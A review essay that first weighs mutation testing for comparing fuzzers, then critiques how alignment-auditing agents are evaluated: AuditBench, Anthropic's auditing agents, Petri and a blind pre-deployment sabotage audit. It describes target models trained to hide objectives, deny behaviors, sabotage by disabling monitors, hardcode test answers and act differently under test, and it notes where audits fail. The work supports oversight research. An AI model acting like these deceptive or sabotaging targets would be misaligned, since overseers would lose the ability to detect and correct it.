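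If that sample is representative, only about 1,600 of the 31,763 surviving mutants could cause a crash, and the fuzzers had already killed about nine in ten of the mutants that could do so in the code they reached. The estimate is rough because it rests on only five cases and the sample gives small programs too much weight. But it suggests that in the code the fuzzers reached, better detection would help much more than better inputs.

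An oracle is whatever decides that a program has misbehaved. The usual way to strengthen a fuzzer's oracle is to add memory checks, and Görz and colleagues repeated the experiment with AddressSanitizer, a standard set of such checks. The share of all mutants that AFL++ killed rose only from 8.8% to 9.1%, but the effect was larger on some individual programs. On curl, a program for transferring data, AFL++ reached about the same code as before but killed 3,531 mutants instead of 2,675, an increase of 32%. On guetzli, its coverage fell by almost half, perhaps because the extra checks slow the program down, and it killed far fewer mutants.

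Memory checks still miss wrong answers. To catch those, a tester needs an independent way to know what the program should do, such as a second program that does the same job or a rule that the output must always satisfy. *An empirical evaluation of fuzz targets using mutation testing* takes this approach with Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. It tests ten fuzzing setups against 726 mutants, with and without assertions, which are checks in the code that stop the program if a condition is false.

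The same gap appears in ordinary testing. *FlyCatcher* (2026) reports that 1,822 of 3,366 mutants of Java programs survived tests that had run the faulty line. The tests did not check anything that the fault had changed.

The best reason to use mutants is that they can show whether memory checks or assertions help a tester find bugs. Code coverage can't, because it is the same with or without them. The Magma benchmark can, but it has only about a hundred bugs. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), an earlier position paper, makes the same case and argues that mutants could help with 10 of 15 open problems in fuzzing research.

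### One year as a competition score

SBFT, an annual workshop on software testing, has compared fuzzers in public competitions using both approaches. The 2023 competition ran eight fuzzers for 23 hours on FuzzBench and measured code coverage and bugs (Liu, Metzman and colleagues, *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, 2023). The organizers of the 2024 competition, who included Görz and his co-author Rahul Gopinath, built mutation analysis into FuzzBench. They used the mutation score as the main measure and the number of mutants covered as a secondary one (*SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, 2024).

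The winner was BandFuzz, which switches between ten existing fuzzers depending on how well each has been doing. Its developers describe the result in *BandFuzz* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025). For each program, a fuzzer's score was the median number of mutants it killed, as a percentage of the best fuzzer's median. BandFuzz averaged 98% over eight programs, and the others averaged 77% to 86%.

Much of that lead came from two programs. On jsoncpp, a JSON parser, BandFuzz killed 1,150 mutants, while the other six fuzzers each killed between 638 and 686. On re2, BandFuzz killed 6,651, while five of the others each killed fewer than 3,700. Without these two programs, BandFuzz would have averaged 97 and the best of the others 94.

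Coverage also hardly distinguished fuzzers on these programs. In a separate experiment by Shi and colleagues, BandFuzz and nine other fuzzers all got a perfect coverage score of 100 on jsoncpp, and all scored above 98 on re2. So once every fuzzer has reached the same code, differences that coverage misses may show up in mutant results. BandFuzz mixes several fuzzers, so it may run the same branches with more varied inputs. But the other fuzzers' mutant results on jsoncpp are so similar that BandFuzz may just have had one technical advantage the others lacked.

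Shi and colleagues also use the competition to play down BandFuzz's narrow lead over AFL++ on coverage, where the average scores were 95.3 and 94.5. The competition results they list do not include AFL++, so they can't show that BandFuzz kills more mutants than AFL++.

The competition returned to coverage in 2025. SBFT's *Fuzzing Competition* describes a score called novelty coverage, which rewards a fuzzer for reaching code that its rivals miss. For each edge, the score multiplies the number of fuzzers that never found it by the share of this fuzzer's trials that did. An edge that five rivals miss and this fuzzer finds in half of its trials is worth 2.5 points, and an edge that every fuzzer finds is worth nothing. For 2026, SBFT's *Tool Competitions* lists contests for testing self-driving cars, drones and web services, but none for general-purpose fuzzers.

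### Do mutants resemble real bugs?

Supporters of mutants point out that, unlike Magma's bugs, mutants do not depend on which tools have found bugs in the past. Mutants occur throughout the code, wherever the operators fit. Görz and colleagues imagine a fuzzer that sends random characters to a program that reads JSON, a structured text format. The fuzzer would find bugs in the code that reads the format but almost none in the rest of the program, so a benchmark made from these bugs would underrate a fuzzer that writes valid JSON.

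In his lecture slides *How to Compare Fuzzers*, Gopinath (2024) adds that the large number of mutants makes it hard to tune a fuzzer to them. He also says they involve no human bias, which goes too far because someone has to choose the mutation operators. In his paper with Görz, he concedes that this choice introduces some unavoidable bias.

To test realism directly, Görz and colleagues checked whether their operators could undo the fixes for 100 recent vulnerabilities, and found an operator that could bring the vulnerability back in 71 cases. For example, one fix required a size to be at least 4, and a mutation that changes the 4 to 0 undoes it exactly. Other matches are looser. If a fix adds a check that rejects bad data, an operator can reverse the check, so that the program accepts bad data but also rejects good data. A test might detect that mutant because normal inputs stop working,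 without ever triggering the vulnerability.

The 71% shows that most real vulnerabilities have a mutant that resembles them, but it doesn't measure how many mutants resemble a real vulnerability. *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (2023) measured this for mutants produced with language models and found that only 3.9% behaved like real vulnerabilities. Both results can be true, in which case a fuzzer's score would depend mostly on mutants unlike any vulnerability. The ranking of fuzzers could still be right if the same fuzzers do well on both kinds of mutant.

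Sceptics can also point to experiments with other artificial bugs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes running eight fuzzers for over 80 years of processor time on 20 programs, which contained both artificial bugs and 50 real, previously reported ones. No fuzzer found any of the real bugs, possibly because they were in very different places from the artificial ones. The artificial bugs came from LAVA-M and a bug-finding contest, so the result doesn't apply directly to mutants, which are spread more widely. But it shows that success with artificial bugs does not guarantee success with real ones.

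#### Evidence from ordinary software tests

Researchers have studied the link between mutants and real bugs much more closely for ordinary tests than for fuzzers. Several studies found that test suites that kill more mutants also find more real bugs. This may be partly because larger suites usually do better at both. Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation largely disappeared when they compared suites of equal size.

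In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with about 101,000 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 pieces of Java code with known bugs. When the models wrote their tests from the corrected code, mutation scores helped predict which models' tests would catch the real bug, even among suites of equal size. The number of tests explained little of this relationship.

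Mutation analysis did not apply when the models saw only the buggy code, because it needs tests that pass on the original program, and a test that exposes an existing bug fails there. Mutation analysis of fuzzers has a similar limitation, and Görz and colleagues chose programs that did not crash during 48 hours of fuzzing. A mutation score therefore measures how well a tool would catch new faults in code that seems to work.

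#### Mutants written by language models

Language models can write more realistic faults than fixed rules because they take account of what the code is for. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measured the share of mutants that were coupled to a real bug, meaning roughly that the same tests catch both. The share was about 52% for the best language-model method, compared with 23.5% for PIT and 38.9% for Major, two standard rule-based tools.

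Researchers also measure similarity by comparing which tests fail. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) uses the Ochiai coefficient, which is the number of tests that fail on both the mutant and the bug, divided by the square root of the total for the mutant multiplied by the total for the bug. If four tests fail on the bug, nine fail on the mutant, and three fail on both, the coefficient is 3/√(4 × 9) = 0.5. A value of 1 means exactly the same tests fail on both.

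Mutants written by language models are more realistic, but *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that they also more often fail to compile or duplicate each other. The paper proposes showing the model the existing tests so that it can place faults where those tests are weak. This is useful for improving one set of tests, but it would be a poor way to compare two fuzzers, because faults designed around one fuzzer's weaknesses would give the other an unfair advantage.

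All this evidence about coupling comes from tests that check a program's results. A fuzzer that detects only crashes misses many of the mutants such tests would catch, so a mutant can be realistic but useless for comparing fuzzers by crashes. No one seems to have published the experiment needed here, which would rank the same fuzzers by mutants on one set of programs and by real bugs on another, as Madadi and colleagues did with coverage and bugs.

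Until someone does, there is little reason to replace known bugs with mutants when ranking fuzzers, especially since coverage gave the same order in the main experiment with a fraction of the computation. Some researchers still prefer faults modeled on past fixes. *ELFuzz* (2025), for example, compares fuzzers using bugs that FixReverter injected into three programs. Mutants are more useful for comparing two ways of detecting faults while keeping the fuzzer and its inputs the same.

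## How have auditing agents been compared so far?

Like Magma and mutation analysis, tests of auditing agents rely on planted faults. Researchers train or instruct a target model to misbehave in a particular way, then count how often an auditor identifies the misbehavior. Most of the larger studies come from Anthropic or its fellowship program, so they share authors, methods and sometimes target models.

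### A game for human auditors

In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The model learned 52 habits that reward models supposedly favor, such as putting chocolate in recipes, and learned to hide the reason for them. According to Anthropic, four teams who knew none of this first investigated the model freely, then received one of the 52 habits and had to explain its root cause.

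Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They could inspect the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team, which did not find it, could only send the model messages. This suggests that access matters, but only one team had limited access, and it may just have been less skilled or less lucky. Nobody can rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

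### Anthropic's three agents

Researchers can run an AI agent on the same target model as often as they like if it starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tests three agents this way.

The investigator agent played the game described above and found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so Bricken and colleagues ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

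According to Wyatt Boyer's reading-group notes on *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the combining agent starts from ten randomly chosen reports. If each report had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one of the ten would be right about 75% of the time, yet the pooled version succeeds only 42% of the time. So either the investigators tend to miss the answer together, or the combining agent often overlooks a correct report. The 13% and 42% rates also come from different amounts of work, since pooling needs at least ten times as much and a single investigation takes three to eight hours. Pooling still makes sense for someone who can run ten investigations.

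The evaluation agent has an easier job. It receives a description of a behavior and builds a test that should distinguish a model with that behavior from one without it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agent ran five times on each of ten target models, whose system prompts (standing instructions) told them how to misbehave. It succeeded in 88% of runs, which would be 44 out of 50. The failures came mostly from a few subtle or rare behaviors, such as deliberately doing poor research, so the 88% depends heavily on how many hard behaviors the researchers included.

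The red-teaming agent is not told what to look for. It holds two conversations for each of 255 seed instructions (short test ideas), and software keeps the 60 most worrying conversations. The agent surfaced seven of the ten behaviors, though a person still has to review the conversations. Boyer notes that the agent sometimes uncovered the behavior by using the target model's instructions, which would not work on a behavior that came from training.

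These comparisons are between versions of the same agent, so they don't show how the agents compare with anyone else's. They indicate that interpretability tools (which examine a model's internals) and a search tool for training data were essential for the investigator's successes. Bricken and colleagues also admit that they developed the investigator on the same game they used to test it. They took measures against overfitting, but testing an agent this way has the same problem as tuning a fuzzer on FuzzBench and then reporting its FuzzBench score.

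### AuditBench's 56 target models

If a tool is tested mainly on one model, a researcher can't tell whether it is good at auditing in general or only at auditing that model. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to fix this. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to play a fictional assistant, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one version slightly favors Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

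There are four target models for each behavior, because the researchers used two ways to implant it and two ways to train the model to deny it. To implant a behavior, they used either:

- *transcripts*, with 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones; or
- *documents*, with 40,000 invented texts reporting that evaluators had seen the assistant behave this way.

At this stage, the document-trained models in the original release still confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%, according to a March 2026 summary by Sheshadri and colleagues. The researchers collected confessions, had a language model rewrite them to remove the admission, and trained the target models on the rewritten answers. For half the models, the training also penalized the original confessions. This stronger version reduced confessions to about 1–2%.

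The auditing agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then makes its ten guesses. The judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepts a guess only if it strongly implies the true behavior.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools, running each set 16 times on each target model, for 896 audits per set and 11,648 in all. That is far more repetition than in most fuzzing papers. But they describe no statistical test, and their written results give success rates without confidence intervals. If the 896 audits were independent, a 95% interval around a success rate of 35% would extend about three percentage points either way. The real uncertainty is larger because audits of the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together.

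The scoring penalizes only misses. Wrong guesses don't lower the score as long as one of the ten is right. Every target model has something to find, so an agent that would report ten alarming behaviors in a normal model loses no points for it.

### Which tools helped?

In every set-up the agent could chat with the target model, and the baseline was the same agent with chat alone. Three of the added tools change how the agent samples text from the target model. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target model's answer. With user sampling, the target model writes the user's messages. With text completion, the target model continues plain text outside any conversation. In "scaffolded" versions of these tools, another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once, and the tool returns all the results.

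| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% each |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering adjusts the target model's internal activity in a direction associated with honest answers. It is one of five white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals. None of the five did as well as the scaffolded tools.

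Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the sampling techniques are valuable but that agents need help using them. But part of the advantage may just come from getting more responses. The 25,000-token limit doesn't count tool output, so an agent can get 100 responses from one call to a scaffolded tool while using very few of its tokens. An agent with only chat has to write each message itself. None of the 13 set-ups gives the agent 100 *ordinary* chat prompts at a time. That ablation would separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the extra samples.

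The averages also hide large differences between kinds of target model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker denial training, and in 82.6% with the stronger. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies a success rate of only about 31% on transcript-trained models. This makes sense, since a model that learned its behavior from documents may well reveal it when writing a document.

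On transcript-trained models with the stronger denial training, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark made only of these models, the hardest to audit, would have shown almost no progress from any tool, while one made only of document-trained models would have shown a very large improvement from scaffolded text completion. Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which kind best represents future models, and they recommend testing on many kinds.

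Different tools also suit different behaviors. In 41 of 64 audits with Petri's transcripts, the agent recognized models that defer to users even when the user is wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it recognized models that withhold information to protect animals in 37 of 64 audits with the transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone. The transcripts help a lot with some behaviors and hurt with others, but the overall rates show only a slight drop, from 35.5% with chat alone to 30.9% with the transcripts.

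The paper presents one of its examples with too little caution. Sparse autoencoders are a white-box tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features with readable labels. With them, the agent's success rate on a document-trained model hostile to AI regulation rose from the 1 in 16 mentioned earlier to 8 in 16. That difference is significant on its own (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.015), but the researchers chose it as an illustration from 672 combinations of added tool and target model. The target model is also one of 12 that they used while developing the tools, including to set a filter for the autoencoder features, and all 12 count toward the benchmark's overall results.

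### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

A full audit is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used quicker checks to develop their tools. In one, they ran a tool on fixed prompts, showed the output to a language model and asked it for ten guesses. In another, a judge model that knew the right answer decided whether at least 10% of the tool's outputs were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well on these checks but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

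The simplest explanation is that agents neglect the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When agents could prefill the target model's response, they often wrote an opening the model would probably have produced anyway, which wastes the tool.

Tools can also distract agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering made target models claim faults they did not have, so agents followed false leads. On document-trained models with the weaker denial training, Petri's transcripts lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering by 11.

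An agent may also get the evidence and misinterpret it. One target model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder tool returned features related to competitive programming, but agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but agents reported it as a flatterer.

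The quick checks are therefore proxy measures, like code coverage for fuzzers. The size of the gap depends on the agent. Haiku 4.5 ignored text completion most of the time, but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model might not. AuditBench's ranking of tools therefore holds for this agent, and a stronger one could well change it.

### A bug in the benchmark

After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviors they had not intended. In about 20% of them, the target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's next message. Nearly all of these came from models with the stronger denial training. On average, 11.2% of that training data had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been.

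They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. On prompts chosen to test for the problem, the worst model's rate of invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The overall results changed little. The success rate with chat alone was about 37% in March and is now 35.5%, and scaffolded tools still perform best. The error still mattered because the user-sampling tool works by making a model write the user's messages. Some of the original models may also have been leaking hints about their training to every agent.

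Whether each target model really has its documented behavior is a separate question. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 show it more than the untrained model does, but this is a weak test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter one to the benchmark's smaller companion models, which use Qwen 3 14B. To pass, a model had to show the behavior in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and to exceed the untrained model's rate by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only 7 of the 13 models screened met these criteria, which the researchers had fixed in advance. The main 56 models may do better, but if a target model hardly ever misbehaves, a failed audit reveals little about the agent.

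### New tools tested on AuditBench

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) presented the first of several newer tools in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of models with known behaviors, then trained one small add-on that makes any of them describe its own behavior when asked. The add-on also works on models that weren't used to train it. With the add-on, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of audits, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool, again with 16 runs per target model.

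The lead of six points may already be out of date. In the corrected version of AuditBench, scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, and Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used figures from before the correction. The two percentages come from different versions of the target models, so they can't show which tool is better. FuzzJIT's reported lead over Fuzzilli may have had a similar cause, but in that case the correction came later, so the researchers could not have known about it.

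They also tried the add-on with a rebuilt version of the model from the 2025 game. Across 100 general questions, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 habits, compared with 2 without the add-on. The answers never mentioned the objective behind those habits, which the human teams had to find.

A trained tool adds another source of randomness, because retraining it would produce a slightly different tool. *WaXup* (2026), which proposes a better way to train such add-ons, handles this properly by averaging results over six independently trained copies and giving 95% confidence intervals. Each target model answers 50 fixed questions, and a judge model checks whether each answer identifies the behavior, so the evaluation doesn't involve an agent.

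AuditBench's poor result for honesty steering depends on how the researchers implemented the tool. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) put its own version into the same agent and audited the document-trained models. The success rate was about 83–91%, compared with 35–39% for the original version and 42–44% without steering. That is about as good as scaffolded text completion on the same kinds of model. The paper attributes the improvement to a better way of applying the adjustment and better examples for finding the "honest" direction. It does not cover transcript-trained models, where most tools struggle, so whether honesty steering is a strong tool in general remains unknown. But it is clearly wrong to conclude from AuditBench that honesty steering makes audits less successful.

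*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same logic to behaviors that nobody implanted. It measures an interpretability tool by how much better a predictor agent performs with the tool than without it. According to Anthropic's summary, no predictor with such tools beat one that only read the transcript.

### Petri and Bloom measure something else

The best-known auditing agent is probably Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic, an auditor model receives a seed instruction and invents a scenario around it. The auditor can write the target model's system prompt, make up tools and their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for various kinds of bad behavior. Bloom, a companion tool, tests one chosen behavior in more depth. Anthropic says it generates the tests without needing labeled correct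 answers.

People mostly use auditing tools to compare target models, running the same auditor and judge on several models to see which scores worst. This is like running AFL on 20 programs to find out which has the most bugs. That can be sensible, but it doesn't show whether AFL is a good fuzzer. If Petri's scenarios never test for a kind of misbehavior, every model will look equally good in that respect.

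Several recent experiments vary the auditor. Most of them concern realism, because a model that notices it is in a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to keep models from noticing, along with 70 new scenarios. Anthropic later measured how easily one can tell Petri's transcripts from real use, and whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments helps. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an independent nonprofit took over the project in May 2026. Petri 3.0, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the target model so that researchers can adjust each independently, which should make it easier to compare auditors. Anthropic also describes an add-on called Dish, which runs tests with the target model's real system prompt and surrounding software.

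*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) shows how much researchers have to hold fixed in such a comparison. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in nearly every experiment. The researchers limited each audit to 30 turns and turned off rewinding, so that each audit produced a single conversation. They dropped 32 of Petri's 181 seed instructions as unsuitable and drew 50 at random from the rest. Only 12 seeds were suitable for Dish, so they added a rephrased copy of each to make the results depend less on the exact wording.

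A more realistic audit doesn't necessarily find more misbehavior. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) tests whether giving the auditor extra context changes how often the target model misbehaves, and finds that it can. This context plays much the same role as a fuzzer's seed inputs, so a comparison of two auditors, like one of two fuzzers, could be misleading if one starts with better material.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that Bloom's developers validated it against known answers, using a small set of models with implanted behaviors. AuditBench's own test of Petri was rather harsh because it used Petri's first version, with Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and the default seeds. Those seeds mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which few of AuditBench's 14 behaviors resemble.

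### A blind test of a real audit

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the procedure Anthropic uses before it releases a model. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting files or disabling a safety monitor, and two harmless versions. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs without knowing how his colleagues had trained them.

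He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. Coin tosses would get all five right only once in 32 attempts on average, so this is reasonable evidence that the procedure works on saboteurs that don't try to hide. This is also the only study here in which an auditor had to clear harmless models.

The agent did much worse without Bowman. Its summary reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. For the other two, it had produced clear examples of sabotage, and the scores of individual transcripts almost always reflected them. But this evidence was lost when the agent summarized thousands of transcripts, many of which showed unrelated odd behavior. Bowman found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. An experimenter who recorded only the final report would have wrongly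 attributed the failure to the agent's search instead of its summary.

The choice of baseline mattered here too. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. Compared with that version, the average scores alone would have flagged every saboteur, but also the two harmless models. Treutlein and colleagues report 90% confidence intervals for the average scores, but warn that the scores have no absolute meaning because they depend on an arbitrary mix of deliberately provocative scenarios.

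### The five choices, study by study

These studies compare tools within one agent, or an agent with and without some kind of help. None compares two separately developed auditing agents on the same target models with the same budget. The grades below are rough and based on the standards that fuzzing researchers have asked one another to meet.

| Study | Baseline | Test subjects | Measure | Settings | Runs and statistics |
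|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Weak: one team with less access | Weak: one model | Good: explanation of a known cause | Good: teams were blind | Weak: four teams, one attempt each |
| Bricken and colleagues, investigator | Fair: same agent without some tools or without pooling | Weak: main model also used for development | Good: explanation of a known cause | Weak: pooling gets at least ten times the work | Fair: repeated runs, but headline rates without intervals |
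| Treutlein and colleagues | Good: harmless models, and the agent without a human | Fair: five models | Good: counts misses and false alarms | Good: same as in a real audit | Weak: one human, one audit per model |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Good: same agent with chat alone | Good: 56 models, though 12 also served for development | Fair: ten guesses, no penalty for false alarms | Fair: some tools supply far more samples | Fair: 896 audits per set of tools, but no test |
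| Shenoy and colleagues | Fair: strong tools, but figures since revised | Good: the same 56 models, none used in training | Fair: same as above | Good: the benchmark's standard agent | Fair: 896 audits with the new tool |
| *WaXup* | Good: earlier training method | Good: AuditBench's models | Fair: the model's own reports, no agent | Good: 50 fixed questions | Good: six trained copies, 95% intervals |

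## How should two auditing agents be compared?

Suppose agent A finds the hidden behavior in 46% of its audits and agent B in 40%. Whether this shows that A is better depends on how much these percentages would change if someone repeated the experiment, and on whether both agents had the same chance to succeed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works out many of the statistical methods for question-and-answer tests of language models. Researchers have since extended these methods to agents and judge models, and most of them also apply to audits.

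### Four sources of variation

If another team built a similar benchmark and repeated the experiment, A's success rate would change for four reasons:

- The behaviors would be different, and some are much easier to find than others. With chat alone, the agent that Sheshadri and colleagues tested found the animal-welfare behavior far more often than deference to users, and the gap of 67 percentage points is much too large to be luck.
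- The target models would be different, because researchers can implant the same behavior in several ways. Averaged over all sets of tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest kind of model in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest.
- The agent would ask different questions, even on the same target model.
- The judge model might reach a different verdict on the same list of guesses.

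Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness between runs, because this changes the system under test. Temperature controls how much chance goes into a language model's choice of words. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. One agent solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature but 20.4% at temperature zero. Results at temperature zero still varied from run to run, much as they do between two fuzzer runs with the same starting number. In one pair of these runs, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second solved the task.

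### More runs or more behaviors?

Suppose a benchmark has B behaviors, with M target models for each, and the agent audits every model R times. Let σ_b² be the variance in success rates between behaviors, σ_m² the variance between models with the same behavior, and σ_r² the variance between runs on the same model. The variance of the overall success rate is then

σ_b²/B + σ_m²/(BM) + σ_r²/(BMR).

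More runs reduce only the last term, while more behaviors reduce all three.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. An audit either succeeds or fails, so at a success rate of 40% the variance of a single audit is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Say that 0.04 of this comes from the behavior, 0.04 from the model and 0.16 from the run. With 14 behaviors, four models for each and one run per model, the variance is 0.04/14 + 0.04/56 + 0.16/56 = 0.0064. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.080, or 8 percentage points. Other designs compare as follows:

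| Behaviors | Models per behavior | Runs per model | Total audits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 1 | 56 | 0.080 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 | 560 | 0.062 |
| 14 | 4 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.060 |
| 28 | 4 | 1 | 112 | 0.057 |
| 56 | 1 | 1 | 56 | 0.065 |

Ten times as many runs reduce the standard error by less than a quarter, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.060. Doubling the number of behaviors reduces it more and takes only 112 audits, so adding behaviors is more useful than repeating runs.

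With AuditBench's 16 runs per model, the standard error would be 0.061, so a 95% confidence interval would extend 12 points either way. Treating all the audits as independent would give only 3 points. Miller found a similar error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one because questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together.

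The components for a real agent can be estimated from any experiment with at least two runs per model:

1. For each target model, take the share p of successful runs and calculate p(1 − p) × R/(R − 1). The average over all models estimates σ_r².
2. For each behavior, calculate the variance of its models' success rates. Average these variances and subtract σ_r²/R to get σ_m².
3. Calculate the variance of the behaviors' average success rates, and subtract σ_m²/M and σ_r²/(MR) to get σ_b².

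Estimating σ_m² on AuditBench requires first subtracting each training method's average success rate. The four models for each behavior come from four deliberately chosen methods, and a repeat of the benchmark would use the same four, but differences between the methods would otherwise inflate σ_m². *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) makes the same adjustment for its tasks, because differences between easy and hard tasks would otherwise look like differences between the agents' configurations.

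### The judge's share

The formula leaves out error from the judge. If a judge model is too generous, its error affects every audit, and adding more behaviors, models or runs won't reduce it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured this error on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Variation between repeats of the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full design, with eight repetitions and 120 times the original cost, reduced it by only another 5%.

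Judges probably disagree less about whether a guess matches a known behavior than about borderline safety cases. As a precaution, two more judges can still score a saved list of guesses, which takes little work compared with the audit that produced it.

When the same judge scores both agents, its general leniency largely cancels out of the comparison, but a preference for one agent's style does not. Judge models tend to favor longer and more confident answers, so they may accept more of one agent's guesses just because that agent writes more.

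*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends correcting an LLM judge's scores with prediction-powered inference. People score a random sample of the results, and the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs is subtracted from the judge's overall average. Suppose the judge accepts 46% of agent A's audits and 40% of agent B's. In the samples that people also scored, the judge's acceptance rate was 5 percentage points higher than theirs for A and 1 point higher for B. The corrected rates are 41% and 39%, so A's lead falls from 6 points to 2.

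The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the correction, which can be large if people score only a few audits. Arawjo's software reports no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. The correction is still needed even if the judge usually agrees with people. In Arawjo's simulations with yes/no verdicts, closer agreement reduced false positives but did not eliminate them.

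### Running both agents on the same models

Two auditing agents, A and B, should be compared on the same models. Otherwise, A may win because its models were easier. On shared models, a hard behavior lowers both agents' success rates, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the difference between them. The relevant variance is then that of A's lead over B across behaviors.

Suppose both agents have the illustrative components above, and that their success rates have a correlation of 0.8 across behaviors and across models. The variance of the lead between behaviors is 2 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.016 instead of 0.08, and the same goes for models. Run-to-run noise does not cancel, so its variance is 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 either way. The smallest lead that an experiment can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors:

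| Runs per model | Standard error, different behaviors | Standard error, same models | Detectable lead, different behaviors | Detectable lead, same models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 32 points | 24 points |
| 16 | 0.087 | 0.042 | 24 points | 12 points |

With 16 runs, pairing halves the smallest lead that can be detected, without requiring more runs. It also makes repeated runs more useful, since run-to-run noise becomes the largest source of variation. Adding new behaviors still improves precision more per audit than repeating runs does, but the advantage is smaller than when estimating a single success rate.

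Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same pattern in ordinary tests of language models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging over many answers per problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4.

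Pairing helps less when the agents have different strengths, as in AuditBench, where Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviors and hurt with others. The average lead then depends heavily on which behaviors the benchmark contains, and a small standard error would be misleading. Researchers should therefore report the lead on each behavior as well as the average.

### When is the benchmark all that matters?

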